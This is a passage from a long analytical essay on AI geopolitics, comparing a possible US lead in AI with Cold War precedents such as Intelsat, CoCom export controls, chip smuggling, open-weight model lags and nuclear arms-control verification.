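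Layne defended his view in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), arguing that supporters of primacy looked only for new great powers and military alliances. They therefore missed quieter forms of balancing such as "leash-slipping", in which a state builds up its ability to act without the leader. The European Union's Galileo satellites, for example, gave Europe its own alternative to the American GPS. After the financial crisis of 2008, Layne argued that power was visibly moving from West to East. He had a point, but the shift came mainly from China's growth, which was driven by trade with the United States and its allies. As in Britain's case, the spread of industry reduced America's lead more than any coalition did.

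Wohlforth's claims that American primacy is durable and that it is peaceful should also be judged separately. Nuno Monteiro avoids the word "stability" in *Unrest Assured* (2011) because scholars have used it to mean durability, peace or both. One state's primacy can be widely accepted without bringing peace to the smaller states that resist it. The great powers did not fight each other after 1991, but the United States fought Iraq twice, bombed Serbia and invaded Afghanistan.

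### A coalition of democracies

Amodei proposed a version of the postwar bargain in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Democracies would form an "entente" that secured the AI supply chain, denied advanced chips to adversaries and gained military superiority. The entente would then offer a wider group of countries the benefits of AI in return for their support. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) describes the hoped-for outcome, in which the benefits would give autocracies a reason not to attack, AI would get information past the censors, and better-educated Chinese citizens would bring about democratic reform themselves.

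This offer would require more of a rival than the Marshall Plan required of Stalin, and he refused that plan. The Chinese government has little reason to accept benefits from people who expect those benefits to help bring about its replacement. The offer makes more sense for undecided countries such as India or Brazil.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) describes the coalition in more detail. Members would freely share chips and the machines that make them, and keep both from adversaries. They would defend one another, coordinate safety rules and drug approvals, and promise not to use AI for repression. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit others that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. Amodei thinks this is urgent because a country three years behind in AI could be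 like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

By autumn 2026, Amodei wanted to use democracies' lead over China in AI partly to gain time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that AI companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead of China. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) repeated that the United States should seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. This approach has a precedent in the 1970s, when the United States negotiated nuclear arms limits with the Soviet Union while CoCom, the Western export-control committee, restricted what the Soviets could buy.

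How much time the lead would give the United States depends on whether one measures it in hardware or in models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one and thinks this is large enough to allow the country to slow down. The Decoder reports an estimate, cited by Anthropic, that Huawei would supply 4 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Despite this gap in hardware, Chinese developers have remained close to the frontier, which Anthropic attributes partly to smuggled chips and to the use of American chips in foreign data centres.

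Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that the dangers would extend beyond the coalition's borders. A biological weapon designed with AI could kill people anywhere, and states outside the coalition would not open their laboratories to the coalition or feel bound by rules they had no part in writing. Developing countries appear in Amodei's plan mainly as recipients of benefits. Ryan prefers the model of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, which included rivals as well as friends.

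The objection is right about the dangers but slightly too harsh on coalitions. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, almost two decades after NATO's founding, and it succeeded largely because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. An AI coalition might likewise come first and a treaty with China later, but the coalition would not work as a substitute for the treaty.

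### Selling AI to allies

The Trump administration's programmes look more like a sales campaign than Amodei's plan does. In July 2025 the president ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program, through which groups of companies offer foreign buyers packages of chips, cloud services and models. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica. The Washington Examiner's *America's AI race against China gets a boost* reports that the department described it as an American-led effort to build a secure supply chain from minerals to data centres.

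Jacob Helberg, the official in charge of Pax Silica, spoke at the Hudson Institute of a race to make American-led systems "the global default". He also warned that opponents were using dependence as a leash. An ally whose hospitals and ministries ran on American models might also feel controlled by its dependence on them. Amodei rejects spreading American technology abroad as the main goal, because he thinks AI is closer to nuclear weapons than to telecommunications.

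Under both approaches, the United States needs partners. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, argued in a 2026 speech that the United States cannot match China's scale alone (Stanford FSI, *To Counter China's Scale, the U.S. Must Build Allied Scale*, 2026). Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (August 2026) argues against the belief in Washington that chip design, cloud computing and frontier research could "lock in" a lasting lead.

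In Kindleberger's terms, selling AI provides less of a public good than opening a market or rescuing foreign banks, because a seller can cut off any customer. In Ikenberry's terms, the main problem is that no rule binds the seller. Allies have already quarrelled with Washington over export controls, and a customer without a vote can settle such a quarrel only by buying elsewhere.

### Intelsat: sharing ownership

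The United States could also offer allies part-ownership of the most advanced AI. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) studies Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that performs as well as the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant mental tasks.

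In the early 1960s the United States was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and it had the money and technology to build a network alone. It chose to build one jointly with other countries, without any serious pressure from abroad. It wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries, and it expected that otherwise the telephone company AT&T would run a monopoly serving only rich countries.

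In 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to work with other nations on satellite communications. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat, with COMSAT as its manager. Members invested capital and paid to use the satellites. In return they got a share of the profits and free access to inventions and technical data. Their companies won contracts in proportion to each member's investment, but only if the companies were competitive on price and quality.

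Votes depended on expected use, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes, and the rules guaranteed that it would never have less than 50.5 percent. But 14 kinds of important decision needed 12.5 percent beyond the American share, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. For decisions on matters such as budgets and launches, this extra requirement fell after 60 days without agreement to 8.5 percent, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely, and the United States still needed support from other members. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

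The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. They accepted Intelsat's lopsided terms partly because the agreement was temporary and Washington had promised to renegotiate it. From 1973 the new terms capped the American vote at 40 percent, began a transfer of management away from COMSAT, and made it easier for members to set up regional systems. Intelsat's network had reached every continent in time to broadcast the 1969 moon landing, while a Soviet rival, Intersputnik, stayed small. Intelsat held a near-monopoly for over a decade, then faced growing competition and became a private company in 2001.

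Intelsat is good evidence that a leader may share control of a valuable technology even when it could act alone. It is weaker evidence about sharing military power, because armed forces built separate satellite systems. An AI developer could not separate civilian and military uses as neatly, since a model that writes good software can also find ways to hack other software. The United States also needed ground stations in foreign countries, so it could not build a global network without their consent.

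Forethought thinks that allies have more bargaining power in AI than they had in satellites, because the United States depends on them more. Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories make the chips that American developers use. But this power would shrink if AI helped the United States build its own supply chain, so the allies would do best to bargain early.

In January 2026 Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* turned the model into a draft treaty. A small group of democracies would found the project and ban the training of frontier AI outside it, and the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. William MacAskill, who wrote the proposal, thinks most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly and from making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

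When the Soviet Union launched a competing network, Intelsat's members could ignore it, whereas the proposed AI project would have to stop a Chinese competitor or come to terms with it. Members' votes would restrain an American government only as long as it respected them. The proposal therefore spreads control over chips and model weights among the members, much as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have spread atomic plants among countries.

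### Winning first and pausing afterwards

A 2026 online essay argues that the world should pause AI development once one side wins military dominance, if it has not paused by then. Its author would prefer an earlier pause. But he thinks one country or coalition will probably be able to overpower all the others within our lifetime, because otherwise hostile great powers would have to keep building better AI forever without any of them gaining a decisive lead. Once one side is dominant, nobody can still argue that a rival will reach superintelligence first, so a pause should be easier to defend.

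In this plan, the winner would use roughly human-level AI to keep the peace and stop anyone from building something smarter. The winner might wait a century before developing more advanced AI. The author thinks human-level AI could be safe enough for this narrow policing job long before anyone could trust it to design superintelligent successors.

One reader cited Bertrand Russell's 1950 prediction that by the end of the century there would be either a world government or a catastrophe such as global war. Another defended the prediction by replying that the United States had dominated the world in 2000. The essayist disagreed. He said Washington would have had trouble stopping a Chinese AI programme in 2000, since China had nuclear weapons and Russia might have responded with its own much larger arsenal. He added that American dominance was too unstable to support a pause that might last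 for centuries, and that much of it had gone by 2026. He has in mind far stronger control, close to a worldwide monopoly on violence.

The end of the Cold War offers the plan some support. With its main rival gone, the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992 and cut its stockpile by more than 40 percent between 1991 and 2000. But spare warheads cost money to keep, while a more capable AI would earn money and might cure diseases, so the winner would have stronger reasons to continue. The author expects the winner to be tempted, and worries that its own AI systems would recommend continuing.

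### Would rivals let an AI leader get that far?

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot stop developing AI while China continues, but asks how Beijing would react to an overwhelming American lead. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI development if they thought American companies were close to AGI. Bauschard writes that a large American lead "could look like a closing window" to China.

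Other critics add that even the United States of the 1990s could not do as it liked. It withdrew from Somalia after a deadly battle, and it failed to stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. A state that wanted to decide how everyone else develops AI would need much more power than the United States had then, and it would provoke more resistance as it sought more power.

Wohlforth's argument that a large enough lead discourages resistance applies to a lead that already exists. The United States became the only superpower because its rival collapsed from within, so a strong and frightened Soviet Union never watched it pull ahead. An AI leader would have to pull ahead while China watched. China might underestimate how fast the leader was moving, as Groves underestimated the Soviet bomb project, but the leader should not count on that.

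Part of Wohlforth's case was that distance reassured other countries, since an American army had to cross an ocean to reach them. Distance would also reassure them less about an AI leader, because AI-run cyberattacks could reach every country at once.

### What an AI leader would still need

American primacy rested on much more than one technology. The United States had the largest economy, the main reserve currency, a navy that could reach any coast and a market that other countries wanted to sell to. Amodei expects AI to become the dominant source of military and economic power, which would make these other advantages matter less. Bauschard replies that someone still has to mine the minerals, build the factories and supply the energy before an AI-designed drone can fly. He is right about the first years of a lead, but the leader will need other resources less after that if AI and robots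 can eventually build the factories too.

The United States also left its rivals their nuclear deterrents, which probably helped them tolerate its primacy. Russia kept thousands of warheads after 1991 and China kept a small arsenal, so neither had to fear conquest, even if it disliked American policy. An AI leader could also settle for primacy and leave those deterrents alone. If it set out to disable them, its rivals would lose their main reason to wait rather than act against it.

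Allied consent is the hardest of the three to predict. The United States needed foreign bases, ground stations and, in the Cold War, soldiers, so it had a reason to keep its promises to allies. An AI leader today needs foreign chips and chip-making machines. If it later needed nothing from its allies, only goodwill would give it a reason to keep its promises. Allies who foresee this would want more than a promise to share benefits. While the leader still needs their chips, they could ask for some of the large data centres to be on their own soil and for a say in what the most advanced models may do.

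## Can a leader keep a technology from its rivals?

For 45 years the United States and its allies tried to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. They probably slowed the Soviet Union down, but it still obtained much of what it wanted. American controls on AI chips target China, which is more capable than the Soviet Union was, but far fewer companies can make these chips than could make most of the goods restricted during the Cold War.

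### How CoCom worked

In 1949 Congress passed the Export Control Act, and the United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. By the end of the 1980s, its 17 members were every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. It never became a treaty. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), a study in the Texas National Security Review, describes it as an informal "gentlemen's agreement", which suited governments that wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade.

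Delegates met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of "dual-use" technologies, which have both civilian and military applications. The lists included computers and software, telecommunications systems, metalworking machinery and power-generating equipment. A related body, ChinCom, did the same for exports to China.

A member could ask for an exception if it could show that an item no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to end up in military hands. During the détente of the 1970s, members received thousands of exceptions a year. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped them build more accurate missiles.

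### Why the list grew

CoCom's members meant to block only military technology, but many goods have both military and civilian uses. During the Korean War, and again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, American officials wanted to weaken the whole Soviet "war economy".

The Pentagon also changed its mind about what it needed to protect. The Bucy Report of 1976 argued that the know-how to design and manufacture a product was more valuable than the product itself. The Pentagon then drew up a list of fifteen broad areas of technology, including software, sensors and computer networking. Military know-how is much harder to separate from civilian know-how than a missile part is from a tractor part. The Bucy Report even favoured controls on computers for ordinary commercial use, because using them would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. This reasoning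 resembles Ding's view that a country gains most from a technology by using it widely.

Presidents also restricted exports to punish Soviet behaviour, including the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky. They restricted some goods that CoCom allowed, such as oil and gas exploration equipment. Congress added to the pressure. Politicians were outraged when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in trucks from a factory with Western equipment, and officials learned that it was safer to ban too much than too little. In the 1980s the Pentagon still insisted on controls for personal computers that, according to The Economist, anybody could buy "at a thousand different places". Britain had made the opposite mistake, leaving the newest machines off its list of forbidden exports.

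### Did the controls work?

Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that the controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Philip Hanson, who wrote the standard study of Soviet imports of Western technology, concluded more cautiously in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power because it helped delay Soviet progress.

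Soviet spies worked to shorten that delay. By the early 1980s the KGB had about 1,000 agents around the world stealing technology, including some 60 at the consulate near Silicon Valley and 100 at the embassy in Tokyo. In 1982 the deputy director of the CIA said that Soviet intelligence operations had supplied about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. Using documents from a Soviet source code-named Farewell, the Pentagon calculated that these efforts had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

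It is hard to see how the lead could have been 10 years or more in the mid-1970s but only two to five years in 1978, as the two Pentagon estimates suggest. The estimates may cover different technologies. Officials also had reasons to skew them, because Mountain was judging his own programme and the later figures supported the case for tighter controls. The estimates are good evidence that a lead existed and shrank, but poor evidence of its length.

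In the best-known breach of CoCom's rules, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines. A Leningrad shipyard used them to make quieter propellers, and NATO could no longer track the submarines that had them. American analysts discovered the propellers in 1987. Toshiba had turned the Soviets down before, but reconsidered when it learned that French companies were already breaking the rules by selling them similar equipment. The French argued in their defence that their machines were only "slightly above" the limit and that CoCom did not work very well anyway.

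The Soviet economy may have been a bigger obstacle to adopting Western technology than CoCom's export controls. A factory manager had a quota to meet, and installing an unfamiliar machine put it at risk. Soviet engineers tried to copy whole Western plants, but by the time a copy worked, the original was out of date. Charles Babbage had described manufacturers with the same problem in 1832. One group of Soviet managers would not accept the instruction "open valve A" from their British suppliers until it said to use both hands, how many turns to make (three) and in which direction.

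Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because it could not absorb and spread the technology it obtained. If they are right, CoCom deserves less credit for the American lead than Mountain gave it, and similar controls would be less effective against a country that is good at using foreign technology.

### Why China is a harder target

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons for the American controls on China. Controls expand over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages other suppliers to defect. The target gets key technologies anyway. The effort also causes quarrels among allies. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington extended its sanctions to European companies working on a pipeline project with the Soviet Union. Margaret Thatcher said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend", and European governments told their companies to ignore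 the Americans.

Lind and Mastanduno expect all three problems to be worse this time. The Warsaw Pact never accounted for more than 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can also retaliate by withholding minerals such as gallium and germanium. The Soviet army directly threatened most of CoCom's members, but China poses no such threat to the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. A CoCom decision applied to every member at once, while the United States now negotiates with each government separately, and Chinese companies have used the gaps between announcements to stockpile chips and equipment.

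The most important difference is that Chinese companies can use the technology they obtain. They learned to make solar panels with help from Australian researchers and Californian investors, and China now accounts for about 80 percent of the world's solar cell exports.

This argument is strong on allies and absorption, but weaker where Lind and Mastanduno suggest that the controls may be speeding up Chinese innovation. Their main evidence is that companies such as Huawei and DeepSeek achieved impressive things under the controls. That shows the controls did not stop the companies, but nobody knows what they would have achieved with all the chips they wanted.

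### How AI capability spreads

A follower needs ideas, among other things, and they spread through published research and people. Even a hint can help, as OpenAI's graph of its o1 model's performance did. Staff who change employers take much more knowledge with them, as Slater did. Huawei has hired many former employees of ASML and other equipment makers for a research centre that is trying to build chip-printing machines.

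A follower can also get a finished model, most easily by downloading one whose developer has published the weights. According to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban could have stopped American companies from releasing weights, but the best open-weight models are Chinese.

Even if a developer sells only access to its model, a rival can train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The developer can look for accounts that are doing this, but their questions resemble those of an ordinary heavy user. There is little public evidence about how often anyone steals a model's weights, and a successful thief would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

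Finally, a rival can work out the same thing for itself. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattack tools from start to finish on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders. Five months later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that a downloadable model from the Chinese company Zhipu was also strong at building such tools. Restricting a model to a few customers makes it much harder to distil, but Anthropic's lead in this skill still lasted less than half a year.

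### How far behind are the followers?

Researchers usually measure the spread of AI by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that scores models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, the lag is the number of days between its release and the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

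The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026 with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. This lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out and reduces it. None had by 3 December, when the lag was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lags at release show no clear trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in early 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days in July 2026.

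In cybersecurity the gap looks longer. The research group Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind the frontier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, scored 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 162, so in October the open-weight model was where the frontier had been in March and April. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

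The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on short cybersecurity tasks as a closed model from February 2026. On longer tasks, it did only about as well as a closed model from November 2025. It therefore lagged closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

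Other estimates use broader tests. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index in the first part of 2026. Mozilla measured the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on the time a person would need. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, separated tests with public questions from those with secret ones.

| Source | What the test covers | Lag in months |
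|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | about 3 |
| Epoch AI | General ability, early 2026 | 4 |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

The lag is longer on secret questions, perhaps because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. It is also longer on AISI's more demanding tasks. The shortest estimates may therefore understate how far behind the followers are on the long, unfamiliar work that would matter most in a contest for dominance. Still, all of these lags are shorter than a year, whereas the Soviet Union took four years to match the American bomb.

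A short lag can still mean a large gap in ability. In Mozilla's data, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a model 4.4 months ahead can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as its follower can. If the doubling time fell to one month and the lag stayed the same, it could handle tasks about 21 times as long. Kokotajlo's two cars illustrate this difference between a lead in time and a lead in progress.

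### Chip controls and how buyers get round them

The American government has concentrated on chips and has not tried to block most of these routes. In 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the software and equipment for making them. Its rules also cover foreign products made with American technology. Chinese buyers and their suppliers found ways round the restrictions, so the administration revised them in October 2023 and again in December 2024. The 2023 revision also required licences for exports to 43 more countries, and the 2024 revision added high-speed memory and 24 more types of equipment.

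Like the CoCom lists, the chip rules became a tool of general foreign policy. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules. By August it had allowed sales again, reportedly because China had relaxed its own controls on minerals. The most advanced chips remained off limits in late 2026. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that Chinese buyers were avoiding American chips even where licences were available.

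There is now strong evidence that smugglers bring banned chips into China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had denied it for years, but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed it was happening. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the American government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to look at some of the chips in its data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Nobody at the hearing established how many chips had reached China.

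Chinese developers can also use chips without importing them. At the same hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that they were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). This was legal for years because the rules covered selling chips but not renting out time on them. ServerNews, a Russian trade publication, cites a South China Morning Post estimate that the computing power China rented abroad equalled about 1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2026 and would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

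That forecast may already be out of date. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, writes that in November 2026 the US government and American AI companies acted against smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation at the same time. It is too early to see any effect on Chinese models.

### Are chips a better chokepoint than looms or computers?

Advanced AI chips are harder for rivals to make than the spinning frame, which a good mechanic could build, or the personal computer, which many companies made by the 1980s. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and only a few companies can use them well. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) count integrated circuits among the goods most vulnerable to a supply cut-off, because they are essential, have few substitutes and come from a few suppliers.

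*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is slower. Somala and Bye think export controls limit Huawei's best ways of catching up. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study Huawei's flagship AI site in Inner Mongolia, and estimates that it has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

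James Lewis, who helped negotiate the looser agreement that followed CoCom, thinks that withholding technology creates competitors. In CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*, he argues that the ban on selling chips to China has only sped up Chinese efforts to make them. He gives several precedents in an article for CEPA, another think tank. When Washington refused to sell drones to Turkey, Turkey built its own and became a major exporter. When Washington blocked satellite sales, European companies developed replacements for American parts. In the 1990s, it limited the speed of the computer chips China could buy, but buyers linked slower chips together, and the limit kept going out of date. Chinese companies now link less powerful AI chips in the same way, which takes more hardware and electricity.

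One of Ding and Dafoe's own examples also shows that a country can cut off a rival's supply of a vital material, but that the rival may find a substitute. In the First World War the British navy stopped Germany from importing the Chilean nitrates it needed for explosives. But German chemists had recently learned to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air. German industry expanded the process enormously, and the country fought on until 1918.

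The blockade failed because Germany already had a substitute it could scale up in time. China is not in that position with the most advanced chips. Its largest chipmaker, SMIC, has made fairly advanced chips on older machines, but many of them are unusable. Lewis himself thinks controls on chip-making equipment, unlike those on the chips, have set China back by years. China was already trying to replace foreign technology before the chip controls began, under a plan it published in 2015, so the controls can explain only part of its effort.

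Whether to sell China the chips as well depends largely on how long the contest will last. Selling them would slow the growth of a Chinese chip industry but give Chinese developers more computing power immediately. Someone who expects the next three or four years to decide who dominates should care more about that immediate computing power, while someone who expects a rivalry of several decades, like the Cold War, has more reason to worry that the ban will help create a competitor to Nvidia.

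### What spreads and what may not

China is much further behind the United States in chips than in models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity the world adds has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. If Nvidia's output grew at the same rates, then about three years ago it was one twenty-fifth of its present size, which is roughly Huawei's output today. By this rough calculation, Huawei is three years behind Nvidia in the computing power it produces, while the best Chinese model is three months behind the best American one.

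Both can be true because a developer needs only part of a country's chips to train one very good model, but needs more to run it for everyone who wants it. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, unveiled the model on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because it lacked enough computing power.

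About 72 percent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If both countries had the same model, the United States could run about seven copies for every copy China ran. The extra copies could serve more businesses, look for more weaknesses in foreign networks or do more AI research. By Ding's theory, this advantage may be worth more than having a slightly better model.

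The advantage is smaller than seven to one where Chinese companies can rent foreign chips. Publishing the weights also helps, because companies in other countries then run the Chinese model on their own machines. This brings Moonshot users and influence, but it does not give the Chinese government more copies to use. Any particular task also needs less computing power over time, so a shortage of chips matters most for the newest and most demanding uses. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, similarly describes them as being in permanent catch-up because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

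The measured lags also leave out models that nobody outside the company can use. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached a given score earlier with private models. Suppose a leader finishes a model four months before releasing it, and a follower publishes its own model one month after finishing it. If the two releases are three months apart, the follower finished six months after the leader. Some of these delays are public. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners two weeks before releasing it to everyone, and Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights ten days after unveiling it. But only the company knows how long it used a model before announcing it.

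When a company keeps a model internal, rivals also lose the easiest ways to acquire its abilities, leaving only theft, departing staff and independent work. If the company used all of the model's copies to build the next one, its lead could grow for months while published comparisons still showed rivals close behind.

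## Could rivals check what a leader is doing?

The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other throughout the Cold War, but from 1972 they agreed to limit their nuclear missiles, and each could usually tell whether the other was complying. Satellites could photograph missile silos, atomic tests left radioactive debris, and inspectors could weigh bomb material. A trained AI model leaves no such traces, but the chips that train it are physical objects that need a lot of power and cooling, so most proposals for checking an AI agreement start with the chips.

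### How Washington learned of the Soviet bomb

In 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, asked who was watching for foreign atomic tests and learned that nobody was. The Air Force took on the job and fitted its weather planes with filter papers to catch the radioactive elements that an atomic explosion makes. These elements barely exist in ordinary air, and the wind can carry them thousands of miles.

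The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. On 3 September, an American B-29 flying from Japan to Alaska brought back a filter paper radioactive enough to set off an alert. It was the US monitoring programme's 112th alert, and the previous 111 had natural causes. Other planes then followed the radioactive cloud to collect more samples. Chemists found short-lived fission products and used their decay to date the explosion to late August.

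Some officials still doubted it. Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, suggested that a Soviet reactor had blown up, which would also have released fission products. A panel chaired by Vannevar Bush, which included Robert Oppenheimer, reviewed the samples and concluded that they were consistent with a bomb. On 23 September, Truman announced only an "atomic explosion", and in January 1953, just after leaving office, he told a reporter he was not convinced that the Russians had a bomb. These doubts probably arose largely because officials had expected a Soviet bomb to take longer. Three weeks after the test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first one in a memorandum.

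The evidence of the Soviet bomb in 1949 was about as good as such evidence gets, yet President Truman doubted it for years. A government that suspects a rival of secretly training a powerful AI will probably have much less to go on, such as a warehouse with unusual cooling. The filters also detected the Soviet bomb only once it existed, not during the years of work before it.

### Limiting what the other side could count

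American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in 1960, and by the end of the decade each country could count the other's missile silos. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) led in 1972 to an agreement that froze the number of launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes. Each side cared more about the missiles and warheads, but the agreement counted launchers because they were easier to see. A silo takes months to dig and stays where it is, while a spare missile in a shed is invisible from orbit. The agreement relied on "national technical means", the diplomats' term for satellites and other ways to gather intelligence from outside a country. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them.

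SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 but the US Senate never ratified, limited missiles that carried several warheads. Satellites could not see how many warheads were under a nose cone, so the negotiators agreed that if a country had ever tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type would count as having them. Many AI proposals take a similar approach and limit chips, because nobody can count dangerous abilities.

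Satellites alone were not enough to verify the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, many of which travelled on trucks. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 while each other's inspectors watched. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one, so American inspectors lived beside the factory for 13 years. They measured what came out of the gate and could X-ray containers big enough to hold a banned missile, but they did not walk round the production lines. Soviet inspectors did much the same at a rocket plant in Utah.

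These inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and the treaty ended in 2019.

### Nuclear accounting and its failure in Iraq

Nuclear power is harder to check than missiles because the same material can fuel a reactor or a bomb. For this reason, the Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946 argued against relying on inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relied on it anyway. The five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons. The other members promised not to get any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their civilian nuclear plants. In return, they were to have access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promised to work towards disarmament.

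The IAEA's basic method is bookkeeping. A country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it and calculate what is missing:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors would probably notice if that much disappeared from a small site, but at a very large one, measurement errors could hide the loss. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to separate about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, and an error of 1 percent would be 80 kilograms, or enough for ten bombs. The agency therefore also uses cameras, seals and inspectors who stay on site.

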